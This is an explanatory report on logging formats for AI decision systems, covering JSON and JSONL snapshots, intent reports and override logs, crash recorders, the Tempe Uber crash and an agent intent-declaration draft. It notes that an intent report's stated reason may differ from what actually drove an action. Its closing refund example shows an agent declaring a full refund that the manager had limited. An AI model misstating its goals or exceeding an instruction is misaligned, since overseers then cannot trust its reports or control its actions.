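# Standardised output artifacts of AI decision systems in JSON and JSONL

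## What these records are and how JSON and JSONL store them

A decision system is software that takes in data about a situation and selects or recommends an action. Examples include a program that steers a warehouse robot and one that scores calls to a child-protection hotline. Many decision systems write files while they run, and engineers, investigators or regulators read those files afterwards to work out what happened. An artifact is an output of this kind, stored as a named file or record with a fixed structure. A schema defines that structure by specifying, in a form software can check, which fields a record must have and what values they may take.

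An artifact may be a snapshot or an append-only log. A snapshot records a whole state at one time, so a reader can understand it without any earlier record. An append-only log is a sequence of records in which the system may add new records, but nobody may edit or delete existing ones. For example, a bank balance is a snapshot, and the list of payments that produced it is an append-only log.

A perception snapshot records how the system interpreted the situation at one moment, such as the objects a robot's sensors picked out or the patient data a clinical program had loaded. An intent report, which the system writes before it acts, records what it is about to do and the reason it gives. An override log records each time a person rejected or changed the system's decision, or took over from the system.

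These three names are descriptive labels, and no single published standard appears to define all three together. Existing formats cover some of the same content under other names. Sato proposes that AI agents declare a goal, a basis for it and a confidence level before each action, which is close to an intent report. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system that labels industrial equipment data. Its JSON record of each decision refers to a stored snapshot of the evidence and includes a numbered list of the human reviewer's interventions, with a reason for each.

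*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) compared more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. None combined model output, rule evaluation, links between systems, and governance data such as human overrides in one record. Solozobov's own format does, but he also chose the criteria, so this is weak evidence in its favour. It is a decision record, a single structured entry that holds the inputs, logic, result and context of one decision.

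### A worked example

Suppose a robot is driving down a warehouse aisle at 1.4 metres per second. Its detector picks out a person 3.1 m ahead, its planner chooses to slow down, and an operator at a control desk presses stop. The example is invented, and so are the field names. The robot first writes `perception_snapshot.json`:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "run_id": "run-0412",
  "decision_id": "d-0007",
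  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22.300Z",
  "model_version": "detector-2.4.1",
  "speed_mps": 1.4,
  "objects": [
    {"class": "person", "distance_m": 3.1, "confidence": 0.94}
  ]
}
```

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a text format for nested data. Curly brackets enclose an object, which is a set of names paired with values. Square brackets enclose an array, which is an ordered list. A value may be a string of text, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, or another object or array. A JSON file normally holds one complete value, which here is a single object.

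*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, does not allow infinity as a number, so a rangefinder that gets no echo has to write `null` or use a separate field. Different programs can be relied on to read whole numbers identically only up to 2<sup>53</sup> − 1, roughly nine quadrillion. A count of nanoseconds since 1970 passed that limit long ago, which is one reason to write times as text. Names within an object should also be unique. If a faulty program wrote `distance_m` twice for the same person, many programs reading the record would keep the last value, others would report an error, and some would return both.

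About 50 milliseconds later the planner writes `intent_report.json`:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "run_id": "run-0412",
  "decision_id": "d-0007",
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22.350Z",
  "model_version": "planner-1.8.0",
  "action": "slow_down",
  "target_speed_mps": 0.5,
  "nearest_person_m": 3.1,
  "confidence": 0.88
}
```

The `schema_version` identifies the version of the field list that the file follows. The `run_id` identifies one period of operation, from start-up to shutdown, and the `decision_id` identifies one decision within it. A run contains thousands of decisions, so in practice the robot would keep these two files in a folder named after the decision. The final Z in `time` indicates Coordinated Universal Time.

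The `model_version` differs between the files because different software produced them. Without this field, an investigator could not tell whether last month's fix to the detector was already in place. `confidence` is the software's own score for its output, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.94 means the detector is right 94 times in 100 only if somebody has calibrated the scores against real outcomes. Solozobov's schema has a field for the date of the last calibration.

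The operator's intervention goes into `override_log.jsonl`, which has three lines:

```json
{"schema_version":"1.0","run_id":"run-0412","decision_id":"d-0007","seq":1,"time":"2026-10-05T09:14:23.100Z","actor":"op-12","event":"override","from":"slow_down","to":"stop"}
{"schema_version":"1.0","run_id":"run-0412","decision_id":"d-0007","seq":2,"time":"2026-10-05T09:15:02.000Z","actor":"op-12","event":"reason","text":"Person was walking backwards towards the robot"}
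{"schema_version":"1.0","run_id":"run-0412","decision_id":"d-0007","seq":3,"time":"2026-10-05T09:16:40.000Z","actor":"op-12","event":"release","to":"automatic"}
```

JSONL, also called JSON Lines or newline-delimited JSON, puts one complete JSON value on each line. The format's documentation, JSON Lines, requires only UTF-8 encoding, a valid JSON value on every line (a blank line is an error), and a newline character as the line terminator. This works because JSON forbids raw line breaks inside strings. If an operator's reason ran to two paragraphs, the program would write the break as the two characters `\n`, and as Real Python's *newline-delimited JSON (NDJSON)* points out, an actual newline can then only mark the end of a record. The file as a whole is not valid JSON.

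This makes JSONL suitable for an append-only log. A program can add a record by writing another line, without having to handle the closing bracket that ends a JSON array. The operator in the example typed a reason 39 seconds after pressing stop, and the system recorded it on a new line, leaving line 1 unchanged. The `seq` number orders the entries, and a jump from 1 to 3 would reveal a missing line. The `from` field holds what the system had chosen, and `to` holds what the person chose instead. The log has no `model_version` or `confidence` because a person made the decisions in it.

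### Checking a file against its schema

A schema for JSON data is usually itself a JSON document. Part of the schema for the perception snapshot might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["schema_version", "run_id", "decision_id",
               "time", "model_version", "objects"],
  "properties": {
    "objects": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
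        "required": ["class", "distance_m", "confidence"],
        "properties": {
          "distance_m": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
          "confidence": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1}
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A program called a validator checks a file against the schema and accepts or rejects it. With this schema, it would reject a snapshot that lacked a `decision_id`, gave a distance as the text `"3.1 m"`, or gave a confidence of 94. It would accept a snapshot without `speed_mps`, because the schema does not require that field.

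The fragment is written in JSON Schema, a language that developers have used for years in several editions and that the Internet Engineering Task Force is now trying to turn into a standard. The current Internet-Draft, *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), is a working document with no standing as a standard. It describes a schema as a rule that sorts all possible JSON values into those inside a set and those outside it. It also requires validation keywords to depend only on the schema and the single input being validated. A validator therefore cannot open a second file or look up whether a person was really in the aisle.

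*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tests which defects schema validation catches. Brandes made up three records of decisions on disputed matters and produced 164 variants, each with one planted defect. Validation rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied and the route for a challenge were all present but empty. Brandes chose the defects and wrote the schema, so the numbers do not estimate how real records fare. A stricter schema could have required text of some minimum length, but no schema can ensure that the text is true, and a false record also passes the three further mechanical checks that Brandes defined.

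### Joining the files and finding a contradiction

All three files in the example carry the `decision_id` d-0007, so a program can gather everything recorded about that decision by collecting every record with that value. The clinical system in *ClinGuard* (2026) puts several such identifiers in each record to link a patient episode, a transaction and the governing rules unambiguously. ai-tool-guard, a code library that permits or blocks the actions of AI agents, also gives each decision an `id` field. According to ai-tool-guard's *decision records*, this field lets a reader match the decision with application logs and with events from a separate approval system.

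Once the files share a key, a reader can combine their values in simple calculations. The stop came 0.8 seconds after the snapshot, and at its recorded speed the robot would have covered about 1.1 m in that time. The accuracy of both figures depends on how closely the robot's clock agrees with the one at the operator's desk.

A join also permits the check that a validator cannot make. The intent report repeats the observation on which the planner relied, in `nearest_person_m`. Suppose that field had held `null`, meaning that the planner knew of no person, while the snapshot still listed one at 3.1 m. Each file would pass validation separately (if the schema allows `null` there, as it must for an empty aisle). A few lines of Python expose the conflict:

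```python
people = [o["distance_m"] for o in snapshot["objects"]
          if o["class"] == "person"]
nearest = min(people, default=None)
if nearest != intent["nearest_person_m"]:
    print("Contradiction in decision", intent["decision_id"])
```

The program finds the smallest distance among all detected people and compares it with the figure in the intent report. If the planner computed its own distance instead of copying the detector's, the comparison would need a tolerance of a few centimetres. A second check could use both files and a site rule to test the action, for example a rule that a robot must slow down or stop when a person is within 5 m.

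A contradiction like this narrows the search for the fault but doesn't identify it. The planner may have read an older snapshot, a filter between the detector and planner may have dropped the person, or the code that writes the report may be at fault while the robot behaved correctly. Agreement between the files doesn't prove that they are correct. If the detector had missed a second person at 2 m, both files would still contain 3.1 and the check would find no contradiction.

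### Why teams fix the names and fields in advance

The Python check above works only because its author knew before the run that a field called `nearest_person_m` would hold a distance in metres. *The Structured Run Logger*, an engineer's project diary, describes searching a log that had no such fixed fields. An overnight run of an AI agent system failed after six hours and left 38,000 lines of free text in six formats that had accumulated over three weeks. Forty minutes of searching turned up part of the cause by accident.

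The engineer then wrote a 42-line logger that adds one JSON object per event to a JSONL file. When a later run stalled, a short filter took about twelve seconds to extract every entry of one type, and those entries showed the system repeating the same wrong suggestion. The two failures were different and nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the ratio of forty minutes to twelve seconds means little. The more lasting benefit was that the live dashboard, replay tool, automated tests and failure-analysis scripts could all read the same file, and the tests didn't depend on how the rest of the system worked.

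Other software projects also use fixed file names. The *Dream Report Contract*, part of an agent tool's documentation, makes `summary.json` and `summary.md` the official outputs of each run and tells developers of later components to read those files rather than invent parallel formats. NVIDIA's *Interpreting the Report* describes the folder layout for a series of safety tests, with a machine-readable `failures.json` at the top, and separate scores for the safety decision and the quality of perception. It warns that some test runs normally produce no perception scores, so a tool that reads the results must not treat their absence as a fault.

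Documentation may name files that the software does not yet produce. OpenAgents, which makes a coding agent, lists three artifacts for each session, including `REPLAY.jsonl`. According to the same page, this file is a target, and the current software writes a different format.

Fixed fields also make runs comparable. With a year of files like those in the example, a warehouse could count how often operators overrode `slow_down` and check whether the rate fell after an update to the planner. This works only if each field means the same thing in every file. If one robot measures distance from its front bumper and another from its centre, both will write valid numbers, but the comparison will be wrong.

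VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes a JSON interface through which one control system can direct mobile robots from different makers. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing JSON: developers can add parameters later, and they can validate messages against schemas. A change in the first part of the interface's version number means that older software may fail, for example because a new field has become compulsory, while a change in the second part usually means an optional addition. The interface is voluntary, and VDA states that it is not a safety standard. DIN's *ISO/FDIS 21423* (2026) lists a draft international standard on the same subject.

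### The cost of a fixed schema

Information that the schema omits is lost unless another file holds it. The operator in the example pressed stop because the person was walking backwards towards the robot. The perception snapshot has no field for a person's direction of movement, so these files can't show whether the detector had detected it. The intent report also has no field for alternatives, so a reader can't tell whether the planner evaluated a full stop and rejected it.

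VDA's interface is a real example of this. The schema for a robot's status message, *state*, has 18 required fields, including whether the robot is driving and its operating mode, such as `AUTOMATIC`, `INTERVENED` or `MANUAL`. Position, speed and planned path are optional. The schema has no top-level field for people the robot has detected, or for who intervened and why. That is reasonable for a format meant for directing traffic, but an investigator with only these messages could say little about the incident in the aisle.

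Decision records often omit the alternatives that the system rejected. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) compares a log that only notes whether a request passed a rule with a record that lists each discarded option and the rule that eliminated it. Chernov wrote six questions that an auditor might ask, and an auditor could answer all six from the record but only two from the log. The record's perfect score is unsurprising because Chernov also designed its format. The log's low score is the more useful finding, since such logs are already widely used.

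Brandes's second study gives some reason to doubt that a free-text field makes up for what a schema leaves out. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove or restrict content send a statement of reasons to a public database with a fixed schema. Brandes drew up ten questions that a record of a decision should answer and found that the schema covers four of them fully, two partly and four not at all. The missing four include why the case was open to dispute and how to challenge the outcome. In 25 real statements from 25 platforms, the free text touched on any of those four in only two. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements with only Brandes checking its work, but the result is what one would expect from people filling in many forms.

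Recording everything is not a solution either, partly because storage costs money. *The Structured Run Logger* adopts a strict rule: "never emit an event you can't name a consumer for." This keeps a log short and every field in use, but people can then use the log to answer only the questions somebody thought of before the run, and accidents tend to raise others. A safety record probably needs a looser rule than a debugging log, with some fields that have no current use but that investigators might need later.

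### Records of behaviour and explanations of a model

None of these files records how a model reached its output. The perception snapshot shows that the detector returned "person" with a score of 0.94, but not which features of the image led to that result or how the network's millions of numerical weights turned those features into a score. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, use other methods to investigate that question.

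Solozobov makes much the same distinction. A program that follows written rules can log each rule it evaluated, which gives a full account of the decision. A neural network keeps no list of rules applied or alternatives considered, so the record can hold only the surrounding facts: the inputs, the model version, the output, and the authority under which the system acted on it. The reason in an intent report is also an output, and it may not match the computation behind the action.

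Records from outside the model still let people check a good deal. If the detector had missed the person, the `objects` array would have been empty, and anyone who compared the snapshot with the warehouse's camera footage would have seen the error. To learn why the detector missed a person in plain view, they would have had to examine the model itself.

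## What automated cars record before a crash

Vehicle recorders are useful examples of what to record and when, but they offer little guidance on JSON itself because they mostly store data in compact binary formats. Investigators have used these records to explain fatal crashes, and the results show which facts a record needs and how much time before a crash it must cover.

Regulators have specified the contents of two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps a list of timed events, such as a driver taking over from the software. Neither is designed to record what the software detected on the road. Companies design those records for their own engineering purposes, and people who need them after a crash usually have to ask the company.

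### The event data recorder

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote its rules for event data recorders (EDRs) in 2006. The rules don't require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but every light vehicle that has one must record the same core fields. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the notice that lengthened the recording period, estimates that 99.5% of model-year 2021 light vehicles had a compliant recorder.

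The recorder keeps recent readings in temporary memory. If a crash is severe enough to cross a set threshold or fire an air bag, the recorder copies those readings into permanent memory. Engineers assume the crash has cut off the main battery, so they add capacitors that store enough energy to finish the copy.

The main fields are as follows, with the older requirement first where the 2024 notice changed it:

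| Fields | Period covered | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, accelerator or throttle position, brake on or off | 5 s before the crash, rising to 20 s | 2, rising to 10 |
| Engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control, steering (only if the recorder stores them) | 5 s before the crash, rising to 20 s | 2, rising to 10 |
| Change in forward speed during the impact | Up to 250 milliseconds after it starts | 100 |
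| Driver's seat belt, air-bag warning lamp | 1 s before the crash | Single reading |
| Time each front air bag took to deploy | During the crash | Single reading |

The 15 compulsory fields include a yes-or-no entry for whether the recorder finished writing the file. Without it, an investigator could mistake a record cut short by a power failure for a complete one.

Pre-crash readings are timed less precisely than one might expect from their sampling rates. Under the rule, a reading labelled "one second before" can come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. That is precise enough to show that a driver braked, but not to settle a dispute over a few tenths of a second.

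NHTSA originally proposed recording eight seconds of data before a crash. After public comments, it settled on five, partly to avoid overloading the recorder's processor and losing the data. Five seconds at two readings per second gives about ten readings per field. The 2024 amendment raises that to about 200.

The amendment is based on a two-part study by researchers at Virginia Tech. They first searched a database of investigated crashes to see how often five seconds of recording was too short. The recorder had missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used recordings of ordinary driving to measure how long drivers' pre-crash actions last, and found that 20 seconds would cover 90% of cases. Without intersections, which take a long time to approach and cross, 12.3 seconds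 would have been enough.

The original deadline for meeting the new requirement was September 2027. After petitions from the industry, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced it with a phase-in that starts with 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles in September 2028 and rises each year to cover all of them from September 2031. Suppliers had argued that longer recordings need more memory and bigger capacitors, which can force them to redesign the circuit board and its housing. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory. NHTSA estimated that the delay would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million, before discounting.

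EDR data is useful for investigating what the car and its driver did. NHTSA began collecting data from Toyota's recorders in 2010, when drivers were reporting that their cars had accelerated by themselves, and says the resulting study helped determine the root cause of each crash. But neither of the rule's two tables of fields has an entry for whether an automated system was driving, what it had detected or what it planned to do. Extending the recording to 20 seconds gives investigators more data from the same fields.

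### The event log in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the whole driving task. According to MarkLines's copy of the regulation, the driver can override the system at any time. The system issues a "transition demand" when the driver has to take over again, and it must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register (2020) lists 57 parties to it.

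In a car like this, control passes between a person and the software. After a crash, people will want to know which of them was driving, and a record of the car's speed doesn't show this. The DSSAD therefore logs events related to control, including activation of the system, a transition demand and an override by the driver. Delegates to a 2022 UN meeting refined the wording of another entry, for an abandoned lane change, according to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle regulation. The log resembles the warehouse robot's override log but also includes the system's requests for help.

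*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the UN working group on both recorders, defines this log's function as helping to establish the cause of any crash and to identify the status of the system and the driver. According to the 2022 report, however, delegates agreed that people could use DSSAD data to decide liability, but that this was not the main goal. The second description fits the log better, because a list of hand-overs can show whether the driver or the system had control at a given moment, but not why the software drove into something.

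A newer UN regulation on automated driving systems in general may expand what cars record. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations endorsed guidance on the DSSAD in June 2025 (UNECE, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)*, 2025). By a 2026 working-party session, the guidance had moved into an annex of the new regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group expected to resolve the two remaining items before the June 2026 meetings. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) summarises advice on which data the system should store, and gives the system's purposes as monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. Both purposes require more than a list of hand-overs. At the 2026 session, Sweden's delegate also asked about updating the storage rules in Regulation 157.

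### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what a fuller record can reveal. On the evening of 18 March, a Volvo XC90 struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

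The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data and reconstructed the last ten seconds. The table below condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar, listed in the table, measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

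| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Pedestrian classified as | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar) | Static | |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static and left lane, alternating | |
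| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | System plans to steer around to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second hold on braking starts |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
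| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | | Operator brakes |

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels made the system's predictions worse than a single wrong label might have. To predict where an object would go, the system combined its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system alternated between predicting that she would stay still and that she would travel along the lane beside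 the car.

The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

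After the delay, the system would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

The timeline also makes it possible to estimate whether the car could have stopped in time. The NTSB put the car about 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. At the recorded speeds, it would have had about 48 m left 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first labelled the woman a bicycle. Within Uber's limits, braking would take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car would cover about 26 m in that time. It would then need about 16 m more to stop, or 42 m in all. If the system had predicted her path correctly when it first labelled her a bicycle, the car would have had just enough room to stop within those limits.

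By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 m remained, and the same method gives a stopping distance of about 40 m. These figures leave out any lag in the brakes and assume the car had to stop completely, though slowing down might have given her time to get across. Even so, the car seems to have lost the distance it needed to stop because its predictions in the earlier seconds were wrong.

### Findings that depended on the perception record

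If the NTSB had had only the readings that the US rule requires, the five-second recording would have started after the car first detected the pedestrian. It would have shown the car travelling at about 44 mph and then slowing slightly, which an investigator could easily have taken for a late reaction to the pedestrian.

The system's data show that 3.6 seconds before impact, it had generated a plan to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. It didn't start planning to slow down for the pedestrian until 0.2 seconds before impact, and a communication delay left it unclear whether that plan took effect before the operator grabbed the wheel. Investigators needed a record of the system's plans as well as the car's movements to tell slowing for the turn from slowing for the pedestrian.

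An ordinary EDR might have saved nothing, because hitting a pedestrian slows a large car very little. The air bags did not deploy, and the recorded speed fell by only about 2 mph in the first 0.7 seconds after impact. The threshold for a sudden deceleration in Volvo's air-bag module was a loss of 7 mph within one second. Volvo's control modules did save between 8 and 15 seconds of data, depending on the module, but a recorder that needs a violent impact to save data is poorly suited to studying collisions with pedestrians.

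An event log like the DSSAD would have shown that the automated system was in control until the operator took over 0.02 seconds before impact. The problem was the design of Uber's software. The system worked as its designers intended and reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a fault log would have been empty.

Video wasn't a substitute either, because the woman becomes visible on the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. The NTSB noted that the cameras made the road look darker than investigators found it on later nights. A viewer with only the video might have concluded that nobody could have detected her sooner.

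The perception record explained only part of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, based mainly on footage from a camera facing her. It showed her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds, covering most of the period in which the system was tracking the pedestrian without alerting anyone. The timeline alone also could not show why each change of label produced a bad prediction. To explain that, investigators needed to know that the software was designed to discard an object's history.

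Uber's car also kept something close to an override log. When an operator took control, a dashboard tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for potentially dangerous situations and one for odd but harmless behaviour, so the operator could give a reason with one touch. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned that it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, tagged the event and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. She did not touch the tablet again. The record is accurate and useful for improving the software, but it had no bearing on the crash because she didn't intervene until it was too late.

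The reconstruction led Uber to change its software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

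Volvo separately simulated the emergency braking it had built into the car, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo used the videos to set 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. Braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, the variations were realistic only because Uber's sensors and cameras had recorded how the pedestrian moved.

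### The Tesla collision snapshot

The company in the Tempe case handed over its data, but in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, the two sides disputed whether a similar record had been available. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on when the car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The intersection had a stop sign and a flashing light, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and McGee admitted that he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it.

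The news site Electrek (2025), in an article strongly critical of Tesla, used the trial transcript to reconstruct what the car did after the crash. Within about three minutes, the car had packed data into a single file called `snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar`, uploaded it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. The file held video from the car's cameras, the kind of data that a regulated event data recorder (EDR) saves, and traffic from the CAN bus, the internal network that links a car's electronic components.

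PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Autopilot computers of the time normally sent their crash data to Tesla and then marked the copy in the car for deletion. Marking a file for deletion usually frees its space for reuse without immediately erasing the contents, so a specialist can sometimes recover the data, but switching the computer on may overwrite it.

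The plaintiffs eventually got the data from the car's computer, with help from an accident-reconstruction engineer they hired and a hacker known as greentheonly. The hacker found the missing data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's storage, along with the collision snapshot that the car had sent to Tesla. The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

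The two sides explained the delay differently. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that Tesla had hidden or lost key evidence, including data and video from the seconds before the crash. Electrek describes years of deception towards both the plaintiffs and the police, who had also asked for the data. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data were there, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot*. The company also said it had produced similar data in other lawsuits.

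The file's existence doesn't show whether Tesla concealed the data or failed to find it. The upload was automatic and standard, so it isn't evidence that anyone at Tesla set out to conceal this crash, and a large company can fail to find a file on its own servers. But the plaintiffs needed an outside expert to prove that the data existed, and Tesla's mistake, if it was one, kept evidence from them.

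The data became key evidence in a trial that examined the final moments before the collision in detail. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla had generally succeeded in earlier cases by blaming the driver, and the driver in this case had admitted he was distracted.

Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports that the jury found Tesla 33% liable in August 2025. The jury held the company liable for $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would set back car safety.

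The missing data may have influenced the punitive award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) discusses the award alongside suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data. However, the size of an award doesn't show how a jury arrived at it, and the jurors could have been responding to other evidence about Autopilot.

### When the company under investigation holds the record

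In both cases, the company held the most informative record of its own product's failure. The Tempe investigation went more smoothly, probably in part because the NTSB doesn't assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A company therefore risks less by giving a file to the NTSB than by giving the same file to a plaintiff's lawyer.

The NTSB still depended heavily on Uber. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical report behind the timeline, lists three members of the group for this part of the investigation: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior adviser from Volvo. It calls the information Uber supplied about the events before the crash a "data summary", while the final report refers to a comprehensive dataset covering the whole trip. Uber also produced the playback of sensor data that investigators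 used to build the timeline.

Such an arrangement is practical, since few outsiders could have interpreted the output of an experimental system. It doesn't seem to have protected Uber from criticism, because the NTSB listed the company's poor safety culture among the causes. But the investigators could check only part of the data independently. Volvo's modules had also recorded the car's motion, and the NTSB confirmed that the two records agreed, but nobody outside Uber had a second record of how the software had classified the pedestrian.

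Regulation partly solves this problem for EDRs by requiring manufacturers whose cars carry a regulated recorder to make a download tool commercially available, so an investigator with lawful access to the car can read the data without the manufacturer's help. NHTSA notes that downloading leaves the original data unchanged in the recorder. The tool is useful only if the car still exists. Insurers often write off wrecked Teslas, so Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, advises owners to ask their insurer to put the car on hold until they know what happened.

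OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that Regulation 157 has no common rules on the availability, access and retrieval of DSSAD data. Some countries also wanted manufacturers to store items the regulation doesn't require, such as location. A single set of rules would benefit OICA's members, but also crash investigators, who might otherwise need a different procedure in each country.

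Wider access also brings risks. In comments on the US rule, a group within the engineering association IEEE warned that a stranger could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. It proposed encrypted digital keys that would protect the data from tampering but keep them available to the owner and people with a legal right to them. The group was promoting IEEE's own standard for automated-driving data. NHTSA kept the fields it had already chosen. Another commenter wanted firm limits on who else could see a driver's speed, braking and seat-belt use.

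Data protection of this kind would not have prevented the dispute in *Benavides*. Once the car had uploaded the file, the plaintiffs couldn't show that it existed. If the car had kept a permanent receipt with the file's name, size and time of upload, they could have asked for the file by name. Tesla could still have refused to hand it over, but could hardly have thought that no file existed. Such a receipt would take up almost no storage and reveal nothing about the driver beyond the fact of the crash.

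Under the present rules, the data that outsiders can get most easily explain the least about automated driving. Anyone with a suitable tool and permission can read a car's speed and braking from its event data recorder (EDR). In the Tempe crash, those readings would have shown the car slowing slightly before it hit a pedestrian. Uber's own record showed that the system kept changing its label for the pedestrian, discarded her tracking history when it did so, and delayed its response by one second. Uber had designed that record for its engineers, and outsiders needed the company's help to read it.

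## Agents that state their intent before acting

In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB could tell whether Uber's car was slowing for a turn or for a pedestrian because Uber had recorded the car's plans. Some designers of software for AI agents want to require agents to state their plans, and to store those statements outside the agents' control. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by sending an email or issuing a refund. An ordinary log might show that a refund went out at 10:02, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

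In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that an agent submit a short JSON declaration before every action. He argues that existing credentials establish what an agent may do, but no standard covers its reasons for doing it.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which means that its author submitted it on his own initiative and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed it. The latest version, 05, is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December. In the header, the author gives "Standards Track" as the intended status. The draft describes a design but reports no trial of it.

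### One declaration from start to finish

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent, "Refund the broken lamp on order 1182, but not the delivery charge." The lamp cost $40 and delivery cost $6. The agent looks up the order and submits the following declaration. The field names are the ones the draft requires, but the values are invented and the identifiers are shortened.

```json
{
  "idp_id": "idp-031",
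  "session_id": "session-88",
  "so_id": "order-1182",
  "mandate_id": "mandate-5",
  "step_sequence": 3,
  "requested_action": "shop:order:refund",
  "declared_goal": {
    "goal_id": "goal-12",
    "description": "Refund order 1182 in full because an item arrived broken"
  },
  "reasoning_basis": {
    "type": "INSTRUCTION",
    "description": "Shop manager's request under mandate-5"
  },
  "confidence_level": 0.92,
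  "hem_urgency": "NONE",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T10:02:11Z"
}
```

The `so_id` identifies the thing the agent wants to act on, and the `mandate_id` identifies the permission it is using. The `requested_action` comes from a fixed vocabulary. The descriptions of the goal and the reasoning are free text, limited to 500 and 1,000 characters respectively.

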